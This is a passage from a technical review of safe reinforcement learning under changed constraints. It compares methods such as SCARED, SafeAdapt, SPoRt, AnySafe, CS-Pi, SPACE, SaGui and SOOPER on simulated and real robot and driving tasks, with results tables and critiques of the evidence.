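### From a new limit to a new cost function

A cost limit is a single number, and behaviour usually changes gradually as it rises, while a cost function can assign a different cost to every action in every situation. Setting CDT's limit to 10 doesn't convey that the cost now counts blocked aisles instead of near misses. The policy needs a description of the new cost or experience of it.

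*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents SCARED, a method first posted in September 2025 that trains a transformer on many randomly generated problems. The transformer's input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes in the same problem, along with the remaining cost allowance. Its parameters stay frozen at deployment, but the policy can use the growing history to infer where the costs are and change its behaviour.

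The constraint applies to every episode, including early ones, when the agent is still exploring. Using a separate multiplier for each episode would require choosing the number of episodes in advance and would make training unstable. SCARED uses one multiplier for all episodes and penalizes only those that exceed the limit. Moeini and colleagues prove that any stable end point of an idealized version of SCARED is feasible and optimal, but they do not prove that training reaches such a point.

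The simplest test uses a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles (25 in the paper's example). The agent sees only its own position and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. The goal and obstacles tended to be near the centre, where the agent starts, during training and near the edges during testing. Two simulated robots faced a similar change in a continuous space. In further tests with running robots, the target speed changed but stayed within the range used in training.

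Over successive episodes, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell in every environment. It also earned more when the limit was higher, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. The rival methods adapted less reliably:

- A transformer trained to imitate the learning histories of a constrained learner did fairly well on the grid. With the hidden obstacles in continuous space its cost didn't fall, and with the four-legged running robot its cost rose while its reward declined.
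- Two methods that update their parameters for each new problem did not change their behaviour when the limit changed.

SCARED itself performed poorly when it could see only a short history.

The test conditions were closer to the training conditions than they may appear. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test layouts become completely different as a parameter that concentrates the obstacles goes to infinity, but they set it to 0.5 in the experiments. At that value, by the formula in their main text, a cell next to the centre is about ten times as likely as a corner to receive an obstacle in training, so obstacles near the edge would have been less common but not absent. On the grid and in the hidden-obstacle tasks, the test limits also lay within the training range.

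Moving the obstacles changes the cost function, so SCARED goes further than CCPO or RCDT, but the kind of cost stayed the same within each environment. The agent also has to step on hidden obstacles to find them, so in this setting it learns the new cost function by incurring the cost. This may be acceptable if violations only scuff paintwork, but not if they cause injuries.

Girstl and colleagues take a different approach in SafeDSR (July 2026), which separates where the policy will go from what it costs to be there. One network estimates the features the policy will encounter after an action, added up over time with discounting. Write this total as M(s, a). The predicted future cost is then

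K(s, a) = w_c · M(s, a),

where the weights w_c say how much each feature costs. A second set of weights does the same for reward.

Suppose two features mark cells A and B of a maze, and an action leads to four discounted steps in A and none in B. If only B is costly, w_c is (0, 1) and the predicted cost is 0. If the costly area moves to A, w_c becomes (1, 0) and the predicted cost becomes 4, while M stays the same. The agent can learn the new weights from the costs of single steps, without completing whole runs.

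But M still describes the old policy's route. Changing w_c lets the agent choose the next action that would be best if it followed the old policy afterwards. If the new constraint requires a very different route, M has to change too. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that a large change of policy generally requires retraining the whole model.

They tested this in their maze of marked cells, where the policy first learned to avoid a diamond-shaped costly area. They then either replaced the diamond with a square that left much less safe space, or swapped nearly all the safe and costly areas so that the agent had to walk where it had learned not to. SafeDSR found a way through in both cases, and with the square it adapted quickly even when only the reward and cost weights changed.

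Its weak point was the features, because an agent that has avoided an area has little data about it and may represent it badly once the area becomes safe. Pretraining the features on random observations from the maze generally helped. Without pretraining, retraining the full model sometimes made performance worse.

Girstl and colleagues present the adaptation results as plots of the agent's routes and of how often it reached the goal safely. They warn against comparing success rates between layouts because some layouts are harder than others. The experiment therefore shows that relearning the weights can work, but not clearly how much training it saves over adapting an ordinary constrained learner.

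SafeDSR was also unreliable when costs stayed fixed. In a separate test with a limit of 5, its average cost was 3.5 in a two-room maze but 26 in a three-room maze. A few very bad runs account for much of the 26, but the middle half of the runs still averaged 5.8. The method can choose only from a short list of actions, and Girstl and colleagues expect difficulty with complex observations such as images.

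The evidence for new limits is therefore much stronger than the evidence for new cost functions. RCDT met new limits on average in most of 34 varied tasks. SCARED and SafeDSR handled costs that moved to new places, mostly in small simulated spaces. Neither paper tests a switch to a different kind of harm.

### Whether someone must foresee the constraints

The main objection to preparing in advance is that designers have to foresee the constraints. A policy trained this way covers only the range they anticipated, which may leave out the constraint that later causes trouble. These methods also don't help with an existing policy that takes no limit as an input until someone trains a replacement.

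For limits, the objection has a fairly good answer. Designers only need to guess a range, not the exact limit, and a wide range is easy to specify. CDT also behaved safely above its range. Strict limits are harder. Bai and colleagues' analysis implies that specifying a wide range is not enough, because the training data must also contain runs that do the task well at very low cost. These runs may be the hardest to collect.

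SCARED and SafeDSR address the objection for cost functions by reducing what designers must foresee. With SCARED, designers choose a family of problems instead of listing every layout. They still need a cost signal at deployment and a sensible limit, which Moeini and colleagues say may require domain knowledge or calibration. SafeDSR doesn't need examples of the new cost function in advance, but its features must include whatever the new cost depends on. If a warehouse robot's features track its distance from workers but not the time it spends in an aisle, no choice of weights can express a rule about blocking aisles.

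Runtime filters can also take the constraint as an input, and language models can read their rules as text, but someone still has to state the constraint correctly.

Designers can also plan to retrain if their forecast proves wrong. Liu and colleagues added randomness to CDT's actions partly so that it could improve through later interaction. A policy trained under many limits may be a better starting point for retraining than one trained under a single limit, but none of these five papers tests this on a constraint outside the range its designers planned for.

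## Placing hard limits on parameters or actions

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still be unsafe in particular situations, because clean runs can offset bad ones. For example, a warehouse robot might enter a crowded aisle on one delivery in ten, averaging eight near misses there and none on other deliveries. If each near miss has a cost of 1, the average cost per delivery is 0.8, which satisfies a limit of 1, but the expected cost once the robot enters the aisle is 8.

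*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires expected future cost to stay within a limit after every sequence of events the policy can produce. In the paper's example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. Both lead to a third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A policy that sees only the current state can never take the action, so it earns nothing, while one that remembers the starting state can take it after the second start and earn γ/2 on average, where γ is the discount factor. A previously trained network without memory may therefore be unable to represent the best policy under such a rule, however long it is retrained.

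Some researchers want rules that hold at every step. According to *SB-TRPO*, most work on safe reinforcement learning uses positive cost limits, such as 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, although no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in critical applications.

Hard limits restrict what the learner or policy can do, instead of penalising it afterwards. Engineers can place them on the network's parameters or action probabilities during training, or on the policy's actions at deployment.

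### A certified box of parameters

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, starts from a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A policy passes if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action is available. At deployment the policy must always take its most probable action, because choosing randomly could result in an unsafe one.

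The most probable action is hard to optimise because it can change abruptly as the parameters change. SafeAdapt therefore checks the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1), the most probable action must be safe. This is because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that.

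The next step is to find how far the parameters can move before a policy might fail this check. Interval bound propagation gives each parameter a range instead of a single value and passes these ranges through the network to compute ranges that the outputs are guaranteed to stay within. Suppose a network's only two parameters are the scores of a safe action and an unsafe one, with values of 2 and 0. If each can move by up to 0.9, then in the worst case the safe action scores 1.1 and the unsafe one scores 0.9. The safe action then has a probability of 0.55, above the threshold of 1/2. If each could move by more than 1, the unsafe action could score higher.

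SafeAdapt searches for the largest such box around the old parameters. Any learning algorithm can then propose an update, and SafeAdapt clips each parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. Every policy produced during training therefore satisfies the old rule, whatever the reward. SPACE's projection in policy space does not guarantee this, because it relies on estimates of cost.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the apples move in the new task. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task.

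| Environment and method | Old task: risky states handled safely | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
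| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a few bad states were enough to ruin most runs after ordinary retraining, and EWC only partly prevented this. A strong enough reward can always outweigh EWC's penalty, but no reward can move a parameter outside the box. The Poisoned Apple result is weaker evidence, since the other methods' mistakes were in states that their policies never reached. The box keeps the policy safe but doesn't preserve its skill. SafeAdapt kept less than half of the 1.96 reward that the original policy earned on the old apple task.

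### When the rule itself is new

SafeAdapt maintains an old constraint while the task changes, whereas a constraint mismatch requires the policy to meet a new one. If the old policy violates the new constraint, no box of parameters around it can be safe, and the algorithm stops without producing one. Engineers must first make the policy comply by some other means. SafeAdapt can then prevent later updates from making it violate the constraint again.

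If both rules must hold, engineers can label an action unsafe whenever either rule forbids it. Every state must still have at least one safe action. If one rule forbids the warehouse robot from going fast because of near misses, and the other forbids it from going slowly because it blocks the aisle, no action can be certified as safe.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, who developed the framework behind SafeAdapt, handle several requirements in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) by computing a safe region for each and keeping updates inside the overlap. When a safety rule has changed, this suggests training inside the old rule's safe region until the policy also meets the new rule, then certifying a second region around that policy, so that the overlap contains at least that policy. However, the learner can still break the new rule during the first stage, and it may never find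 a policy that meets both rules. Such a failure wouldn't show whether the rules conflict or the old rule's region is too small.

The grid-world experiments provide little evidence about this case. The network's input identifies the task in Frozen Lake and includes the positions of the apples in Poisoned Apple. The network could therefore learn different behaviour for the two tasks instead of having to satisfy old and new rules in the same situation.

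Loosening a rule can make a safe policy fail the check, which is a smaller problem. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, and only the first is safe. The policy passes the check because 0.55 exceeds the threshold of 1/2. If a new rule also permits the second action, the safe total rises to 0.60 but the threshold rises to 2/3, so the policy fails. Engineers can keep the old certificate, since a policy that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the looser one.

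A more basic objection is that someone has to know which actions are unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues reply that engineers can often write such a rule without knowing the full dynamics, for example that moving toward an adjacent hole is unsafe. That works well on a grid, but a car's action may be safe for the next tenth of a second and still make a crash unavoidable. Engineers would therefore also have to label as unsafe every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. SafeAdapt also has to check every risky state, so it only works when there are finitely many.

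The certified box may also be too small to be useful. A box containing only the old policy is always valid if that policy is safe, but it permits no learning. Interval bounds become looser as a network gets deeper, which shrinks the box. Anisimov and colleagues don't guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task. When they enlarged Frozen Lake to an eight-by-eight grid, safety on the old task stayed perfect and performance on the new one fell modestly.

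Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that even the largest region may be wide only in directions that don't help with the next task. They suggest fixing the parameters that matter most to the old behaviour and certifying ranges for the rest. If engineers have data from the next task, they can use it to choose which directions to widen.

### A cap on how much likelier any action becomes

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) limits action probabilities instead of parameters. In any state, the new policy may make an action at most α times as likely as it was under the old policy. If α is 1.2 and the old policy takes an action 10% of the time in a given state, the new policy may take it at most 12% of the time.

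This gives a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. If the old policy breaks the safety rule in at most a fraction ε of runs, the new policy does so in at most

ε α^T

of them, where T is the number of steps in a run. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The responses follow the same probabilities as before, and each of the T action probabilities grows by a factor of at most α. Every unsafe run therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely.

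Engineers can estimate an upper bound ε on the old policy's failure rate without a model of the environment by running the policy many times. If all N runs are safe, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For example, 10,000 safe runs would put the failure rate below 0.0016 with a one-in-ten-million chance of error.

The bound loosens quickly as runs get longer, because the number of steps, T, is its exponent. In the experiment by Cloete and colleagues, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a hazard, and about 10,000 runs of the old policy gave ε = 0.009. With T = 21, the bound is about 0.1 at α = 1.12 and reaches 1 at α = 1.25, where it guarantees nothing. Runs lasted only 21 steps partly because the robot chose a new action a tenth as often as usual. With T = 100, α would have to be about 1.024 to keep the bound at 0.1. The bound of Achiam and colleagues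 on the change in cost has a similar problem with long horizons.

SPoRt enforces the cap by replacing the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the nearest ones that satisfy it. This takes a few milliseconds. The learner can also train with this correction in place, so only the corrected policy ever acts. Cloete and colleagues tested a policy trained this way and one trained beforehand to drive straight at the goal.

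In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the measured upper bound on the failure rate stayed near 0.025 as α increased from 1 to 1.25, while the theoretical bound rose to 1. At α = 1 the policy is unchanged, so the measured bound starts above 0.009 because it comes from fewer runs. For the policy trained with the cap in place, the measured bound was still about 0.025 at α = 100. The policy trained before the cap was added became much less safe at that setting, and its average path crossed the hazard.

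Most of the improvement in performance came at values of α for which the guarantee was useless. The average time to reach the goal fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7 at α = 1.12, and to 12.0 for the policy trained with the cap at α = 100.

When the constraint changes, engineers would have to measure ε under the new rule, which they could do by rechecking recorded runs of the old policy. Because α can't be less than 1, the bound is never lower than the old policy's failure rate under that rule. SPoRt can therefore protect a policy that already meets the new rule while it learns something else, but it can't certify that a policy that breaks the rule has improved.

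The bound also grows when the policy becomes more cautious. If the warehouse robot goes slowly two times in three instead of one in three, the probability of the slow action doubles. Over 21 such decisions, the bound grows by a factor of about two million, even though the robot may have become safer.

### A stricter training limit as a margin

Engineers can prepare for some loss of safety at deployment by training under a stricter limit than the one they need. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much safety can be lost when a policy trained on a simplified cascade system is used on the full one. In a cascade system, one part affects another but not the reverse. For example, a drone's tilt affects where it flies, but its position doesn't affect its tilt. The researchers train the policy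 on a simplified drone that takes any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a separate controller follows the commands, always with some lag.

If the expected number of unsafe steps per training run is at most δ, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − ρ).

Here e₀ is the initial gap between the commanded and actual tilt, and D is an upper bound on the total change in the command over the run. At each step, a fraction ρ of the gap remains, and a change in the command adds at most β times its size to the gap. L measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's next position and velocity.

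If the last term is 0.03 and engineers want the drone to be safe in 95% of runs, they have to train with δ = 0.02 instead of 0.05. If the last term were 0.06, no training limit would be strict enough, and they would need a better controller or a policy that changes its commands more gently. Training with a stricter limit can also change how abruptly the policy steers, and therefore D, so engineers would have to check the margin again after training.

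Rabiei and colleagues trained a simulated drone with δ = 0.025 to fly to a goal on the edge of the safe area. They then tested it from 100 starting points with each of several controllers that differed in speed and damping. It left the safe area only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which were also the ones that tracked commands badly. The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety, but it doesn't test how much a stricter limit helps because they did not vary δ.

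Here, the dynamics differ between training and deployment, but the safety rule stays the same. The same kind of margin can cover a cost limit that engineers don't yet know exactly, at some loss of reward. It doesn't protect against a new cost function, under which the more cautious policy may be the one that breaks the rule.

### A filter that takes the constraint as an input

Limits can be applied at deployment by checking the old network's actions as it runs, without changing the network. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining cost budget into a threshold for the next action. If a budget of 6 remained for three steps, an even split would allow each action a cost of 2, but the method also considers context.

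Most safety filters enforce one rule that engineers chose in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the rule at deployment with a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how actions will change it. Another network measures how similar the current situation is to the picture.

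AnySafe learns to estimate how close the system would come to the pictured outcome even if it did everything possible to avoid it. Similarity alone would trigger the filter too late, since a moving car, for example, may already be unable to stop. Before each action, the filter makes this estimate for the situation the action would lead to, and substitutes an avoiding action if the system would come too close. Training uses random images from the world model's data as forbidden outcomes, so one filter learns to handle many constraints.

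The filter also needs a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that should count as the same failure and set the threshold so that the filter recognises a chosen share of such pairs, for example 90%. This method, called conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee for the similarity measure. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the filter's predictions about which failures it can still avoid, but they assume these errors are small.

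AnySafe's first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. From starting points where a collision was avoidable, AnySafe kept the car safe 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter trained for a single constraint, so adapting to many constraints didn't reduce safety. Without the network that measures similarity, AnySafe's rate fell to 83.6%. With the threshold calibrated for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

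In a test on a real robot arm, a person swept small objects across a table with a brush while AnySafe filtered the movements. In 30 recorded sweeps toward various forbidden regions, the objects were too close to the region less than 2% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also compared AnySafe with three filters trained for fixed regions. When the forbidden region lay between two of those fixed regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

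AnySafe has only been shown to work for images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn which similarities matter. A single image also can't express some rules, such as a limit on how many minutes a robot may spend in an aisle, because it doesn't show how long the robot has been there.

Anisimov and colleagues object to runtime filters in general because filters leave the policy unchanged. A filter can hide that a policy no longer behaves safely on its own, and the danger returns if the filter fails or someone removes it. But leaving the policy unchanged is useful when the constraint changes often, because engineers can enforce a new rule without retraining the policy or losing its old behaviour. The drawback is that the policy was not trained with the filter, so if the filter keeps overriding it, the robot may stay safe without finishing the task.

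### Allowed actions that the policy would still take

The simplest way to correct a forbidden action is to project it, replacing it with the nearest allowed one. This can produce an action that the policy would almost never choose. Suppose a robot learned from demonstrations to pass an obstacle either well to the left or well to the right, and something now blocks the left-hand route. The nearest allowed movement may take the robot close along the edge of the blockage, even though it also learned a good route on the right.

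Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, tested this with a policy whose actions formed two clusters in a plane. They blocked one cluster completely and looked at 241 actions that had landed in it. Projection made every action safe but moved none to the open cluster. The projected actions were typically about 35 times less likely under the policy than the originals. CS-Pi moved 85.9% of the actions to the open cluster, where they were nearly as likely as before.

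CS-Pi works with policies that generate a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. It proceeds as follows:

1. The policy generates an action, and CS-Pi projects it onto the allowed set. The distance the projection moves it is d.
2. If d is almost zero, the action was already safe and the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, CS-Pi mixes the projected action with fresh noise, giving the action a weight of k/(k + d) and the noise the rest.
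4. The policy removes the noise to produce a new action, and the process repeats.

With k = 10, an action that moved by 0.1 keeps 99% of the weight, so the next attempt stays close to it. An action that moved by 6 keeps only 62.5%, which gives the policy a chance to switch to a different route. The method is equivalent to projection when k is very large and to rejection sampling when k is very small. Rejection sampling generates new actions from scratch until one is safe, which can take very long when safe actions are rare.

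Gradient guidance, the most common alternative, steers the noise removal toward actions with a low collision cost. To calculate that cost, it has to estimate the final action before the noise is gone, which it does by averaging the actions that are still possible. The average can be useless even when every possible action is good. In one example, two arm positions each put the robot's hand within 0.02 millimetres of the same point, but their average put it 31 centimetres away.

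In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pick a cube from a shelf and place it on a table, with obstacles that were absent during training. The results table covers 150 tasks.

| Method | Completed safely | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Rejection, up to 100 attempts | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% |
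| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% |

Projection and CS-Pi both avoided most collisions. The main difference was that projection often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. Four repeat evaluations of CS-Pi averaged 75.8%, so the 81.3% figure is probably somewhat high, but its advantage over projection is still large. But implausible actions don't always prevent success. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, projection safely completed 99.8% of runs and CS-Pi completed 99.0%.

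When a real robot arm had to put an apple on a plate, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and the unchanged policy in 2. With so few trials, the difference between CS-Pi and projection could easily be due to chance.

CS-Pi requires a known allowed set and a way to find the nearest point in it. On the real arm, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated boxes around the obstacles from camera images only once per run, so a moving obstacle or a misplaced box would go unnoticed. They also have no proof that the repeated attempts end in a safe action, and when the attempts fail, CS-Pi carries out the last projection. This happened for 4.8% of the action sequences on the real arm, and those sequences typically overlapped the forbidden region by about a centimetre. CS-Pi also checks safety only to the end of the current sequence, which may be safe itself but leave the robot with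 no safe way to continue.

No sampling method can help when the new constraint forbids everything the policy has learned to do. In that case CS-Pi falls back on projection, and the distance d stops shrinking from one attempt to the next. Engineers can treat this plateau as a sign that the old policy lacks the skill the new constraint requires and needs more training.

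## Whether old policies help, and how many violations learning costs

Engineers who reuse a policy under a new constraint want to save training time and avoid accidents during training. These aims can conflict because the most skilled policy may be one that breaks the new constraint, and a learner that stays close to it will break the constraint too.

The main evidence on whether an old policy helps after the constraints change comes from tests of SPACE, a method that keeps the new policy within an adjustable distance of the old one. Three later methods aim to reduce accidents during training by letting the old policy take control when the learner gets into danger.

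### What the SPACE experiments measured

Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five kinds of simulated task, with five runs of each method.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Each red apple collected | 0.5 (point robot), 0.2 (four-legged robot) |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Each step outside a strip narrower than the circle | 5 |
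| Grid | Fast traffic through a grid of junctions | Lights that stay red for more than 7 seconds | 0 |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles getting through a merge | Human drivers stuck at low speed for more than 10 seconds | 0 |
| Car racing | Covering the track quickly | Each use of the brakes | 5 |

In the gather and circle tasks, the old policy either exceeded the new cost limit or was cautious, with a cost near zero. In the traffic tasks, its cost was close to the limit. For car racing, a policy was trained on a 20-minute recording of a person playing, who had been told to stay in the lane but not about the limit on braking. It earned a reward of only about 5.

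On average, SPACE earned 40% more reward than the other five methods, with a tenth as many violations. It was the only method that met the limit in every task, and it reached the limit at least twice as fast as the others. Four of the other methods also learned from the old policy, by adding an imitation penalty to the reward, so most of these results compare different ways of using an old policy. The fifth, PCPO, is effectively SPACE without the old policy, so comparing the two gives the best evidence of whether the old policy helped.

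The old policy helped most clearly in car racing, where SPACE had accumulated about a third as many violations as PCPO by the time both reached a reward of 40. The old policy was weak, and it was trained on the driving of a human player who didn't know the constraint. SPACE's policy moved toward it at first and away from it later, so even this weak policy was useful early in learning.

The bottleneck result is weaker evidence. SPACE earned at least 10% more reward than the best competing method, but its guide was a policy that PCPO had already trained on the same task. A fair comparison would add the violations from that training run to SPACE's total. The guide had also learned under the same constraint, so there was no mismatch.

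In the grid task, the guide exceeded the limit of zero, yet SPACE met the limit sooner with its help than without it. SPACE's final reward was lower than that of the other methods, but none of them had found a policy that met the constraint. SPACE's lower reward may be due to meeting the constraint, so it is weak evidence about whether the guide helped.

### Costly and cautious guides

In the gather and circle tasks, SPACE met the safety limit with both the cautious guide policy and the less cautious one. Reward rose faster at first with the less cautious guide, and faster later with the cautious one. Yang and colleagues attribute the early advantage to the less cautious guide's higher reward. They attribute the later advantage to the cautious guide satisfying the constraint, which lets the learner copy it without breaking the constraint.

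The more detailed results suggest that the better guide depends on whether the robot already complies with the limit before training. The point robot initially exceeded the limit, and a cautious guide helped it comply quickly. The four-legged robot complied from the start, and in the gather task a less cautious guide raised its reward sooner, at around update 200 of 1,500. Its final reward was the same with either guide, because by then its policy was allowed to differ more from the guide's and the guide had little influence.

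In these tests, the guide with the higher safety cost also earned more reward, so the early advantage may come entirely from its skill. A cautious policy with the same reward might have been an even better guide, but such a policy is not always available.

When the four-legged robot had to move in a circle, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with its adjustable radius as with a fixed one. The gain came from being able to move away from the old policy, so staying close to that policy had limited the learner's reward. In the gather task with the point robot, adjusting the radius made no difference to the reward.

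### Other ways to use the same policy

Yang and colleagues also tried pre-training. The learner first imitated the old policy until it earned the same reward, then trained to earn more. In three of the four gather and circle tasks, it stayed within the limit but rarely improved after the first stage. In the fourth, gather with the point robot, it only matched the old policy's reward, while SPACE earned more. In car racing, it eventually earned as much as SPACE but learned more slowly and violated the constraint more often.

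They attribute the lack of improvement to the pre-trained policy's low randomness. If so, the remedy might be to make the policy more random before retraining it, rather than to keep a guide. The paper describes the second stage without mentioning a cost constraint, so the experiment is a poor test of the constrained retraining discussed earlier. Mani and colleagues did use a constrained learner, and in their test a transferred policy learned a new task faster than a new policy did.

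The strongest contrary result is that methods with a fading imitation weight matched SPACE or did slightly better on both reward and cost in the point-robot and four-legged-robot tasks. As noted earlier, the published formula would keep their weights at 1 throughout. But they performed differently from the fixed-weight methods, which suggests that the weights did fade in the code.

SPACE's advantage over fading weights therefore comes from the traffic and car-racing tasks. In car racing, one of the two fading-weight methods could not improve its reward because it was slow to satisfy the constraint. Tuning also helped SPACE, as the choice between its two projections changed the final reward by 25% in the gather task with the point robot.

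Overall, the experiments support using a policy as a temporary guide even if it breaks the new constraint. They give much weaker support for the specific way SPACE controls that policy's influence.

### Violations during learning

The SPACE paper describes the cost projection as ensuring that the policy satisfies the constraint at every iteration. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the agent still violates the constraint while learning, because it has to try various actions to find a policy that complies. In both point-robot tasks, the policy exceeded the limit when training began. SPACE reduces the number of violations but can't prevent them all, because the learner chooses every action.

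SaGui, the method of Qisong Yang and colleagues, lets its safe guide act too. The student starts each run, and if a step incurs a cost, the guide immediately takes over for the rest of the run. SaGui keeps the student close to the guide by using the Lagrange multiplier on cost as the imitation weight.

The SaGui experiments used 10 random seeds in each of three navigation environments. The simplest had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase, all in new positions for each run. SaGui stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all three. Constrained learners that started from scratch exceeded the limit early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe.

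Another method, expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO), also stayed safe during training. However, it relied on an expert that had already trained on the final task, and its student was not safe when acting without the expert.

Initializing a learner with a safe policy worked much less well than letting a safe policy act during training. Yang and colleagues pre-trained two constrained learners on the same auxiliary reward as the guide, then continued training them on the final task. Pre-training did not make later training safer and sometimes made learning worse. This was clearest in the learner that also kept its reward estimates from pre-training, a problem Marvel tries to fix by re-estimating them. Both learners did worse than SaGui even though they had pre-trained with the final task's observations, which gave them an advantage.

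Further tests showed that SaGui was safe early in training because the guide acted, but that the student also needed experience of its own. When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

Yang and colleagues also rewarded the guide for moving around, because a guide trained only to act as randomly as possible within the limit explored less. That guide was just as safe, but its student needed more experience to do well. The student also learned more slowly when the imitation weight was fixed or faded steadily, although fading weights worked well in some of the SPACE experiments.

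SaGui's guarantee applies only when the guide is safe, so it doesn't cover a guide that breaks the new constraint. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may provide no useful safety information if the cost function changes. They also don't count violations during the guide's training, which takes place where accidents are acceptable. Because the guide takes over only after a cost has occurred, switching to it can't enforce a cost limit of zero.

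### Switching before the limit is reached

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, tries to switch to the old policy before the learner exceeds the limit. At each step t, it allows the learner's proposed action only if

C_t + γᵗQ(s_t, a_t) < h_C,

where C_t is the discounted cost so far in the run. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes this action and the old policy then takes over. Otherwise, the old policy acts.

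For example, suppose the limit is 5, the run has already accumulated a cost of 3, and future costs are not discounted. The learner may take an action with an estimated future cost of 1.5, because the total is 4.5. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is 5.5 and the old policy acts instead. SOOPER raises the estimate wherever its model of the environment is uncertain, so the learner can usually take more actions as data reduces that uncertainty.

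The learner practises inside the model. When the old policy would have to take over, the simulated run ends and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the old policy would earn from there. The learner therefore gains by finding behaviour that is better than the old policy's and does not trigger a takeover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof requires an old policy of the cautious kind described earlier, a well-calibrated model and sufficiently regular dynamics. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks as learning continues.

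SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks in which the old policy had been trained under different dynamics. The three rival methods started from the same old policy, and two of them were ordinary constrained learners. Only SOOPER stayed within the safety limit in every task, and its reward was at least about as high as that of any rival that stayed within the limit. This supports SaGui's finding that an old policy can be more useful for safety as a fallback than as a starting point.

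Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, using an old policy from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER reached roughly twice the old policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout. The reported costs are averages, and each measurement in the simulated tests normally averaged 128 runs.

SOOPER suits an overly cautious policy, such as one trained under a limit of 2 and reused under a limit of 5. It can't make a dangerous policy into a safe fallback. If the old policy's expected cost is 8 under a limit of 5, most proposed actions will fail the test at the start of a run, and SOOPER will then switch to the old policy, which causes the violation.

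### A teacher without a safety guarantee

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Wenjie Huang and colleagues train a student policy to change lanes on a simulated highway. Their method, SRATRL, uses the old policy as a teacher but does not assume that it is a safety expert. The cost rises when the time gap to a nearby vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds. If the cost of a step exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the run. The threshold rises as the teacher intervenes less often.

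The table gives results after training. The first three columns of numbers average results across light, medium and heavy traffic. The last column comes from a test in which the surrounding vehicles followed paths recorded on a real highway.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Runs with a crash | Crashes with recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 47.1 | 0.12 | 1.3% | 9% |
| EGPO | 44.9 | 0.61 | 2.7% | 11% |
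| Fine-tuned teacher | 44.3 | 0.84 | 3.3% | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, from scratch | 42.6 | 0.72 | 5.3% | 15% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, from scratch | 44.0 | 1.82 | 7.7% | 39% |

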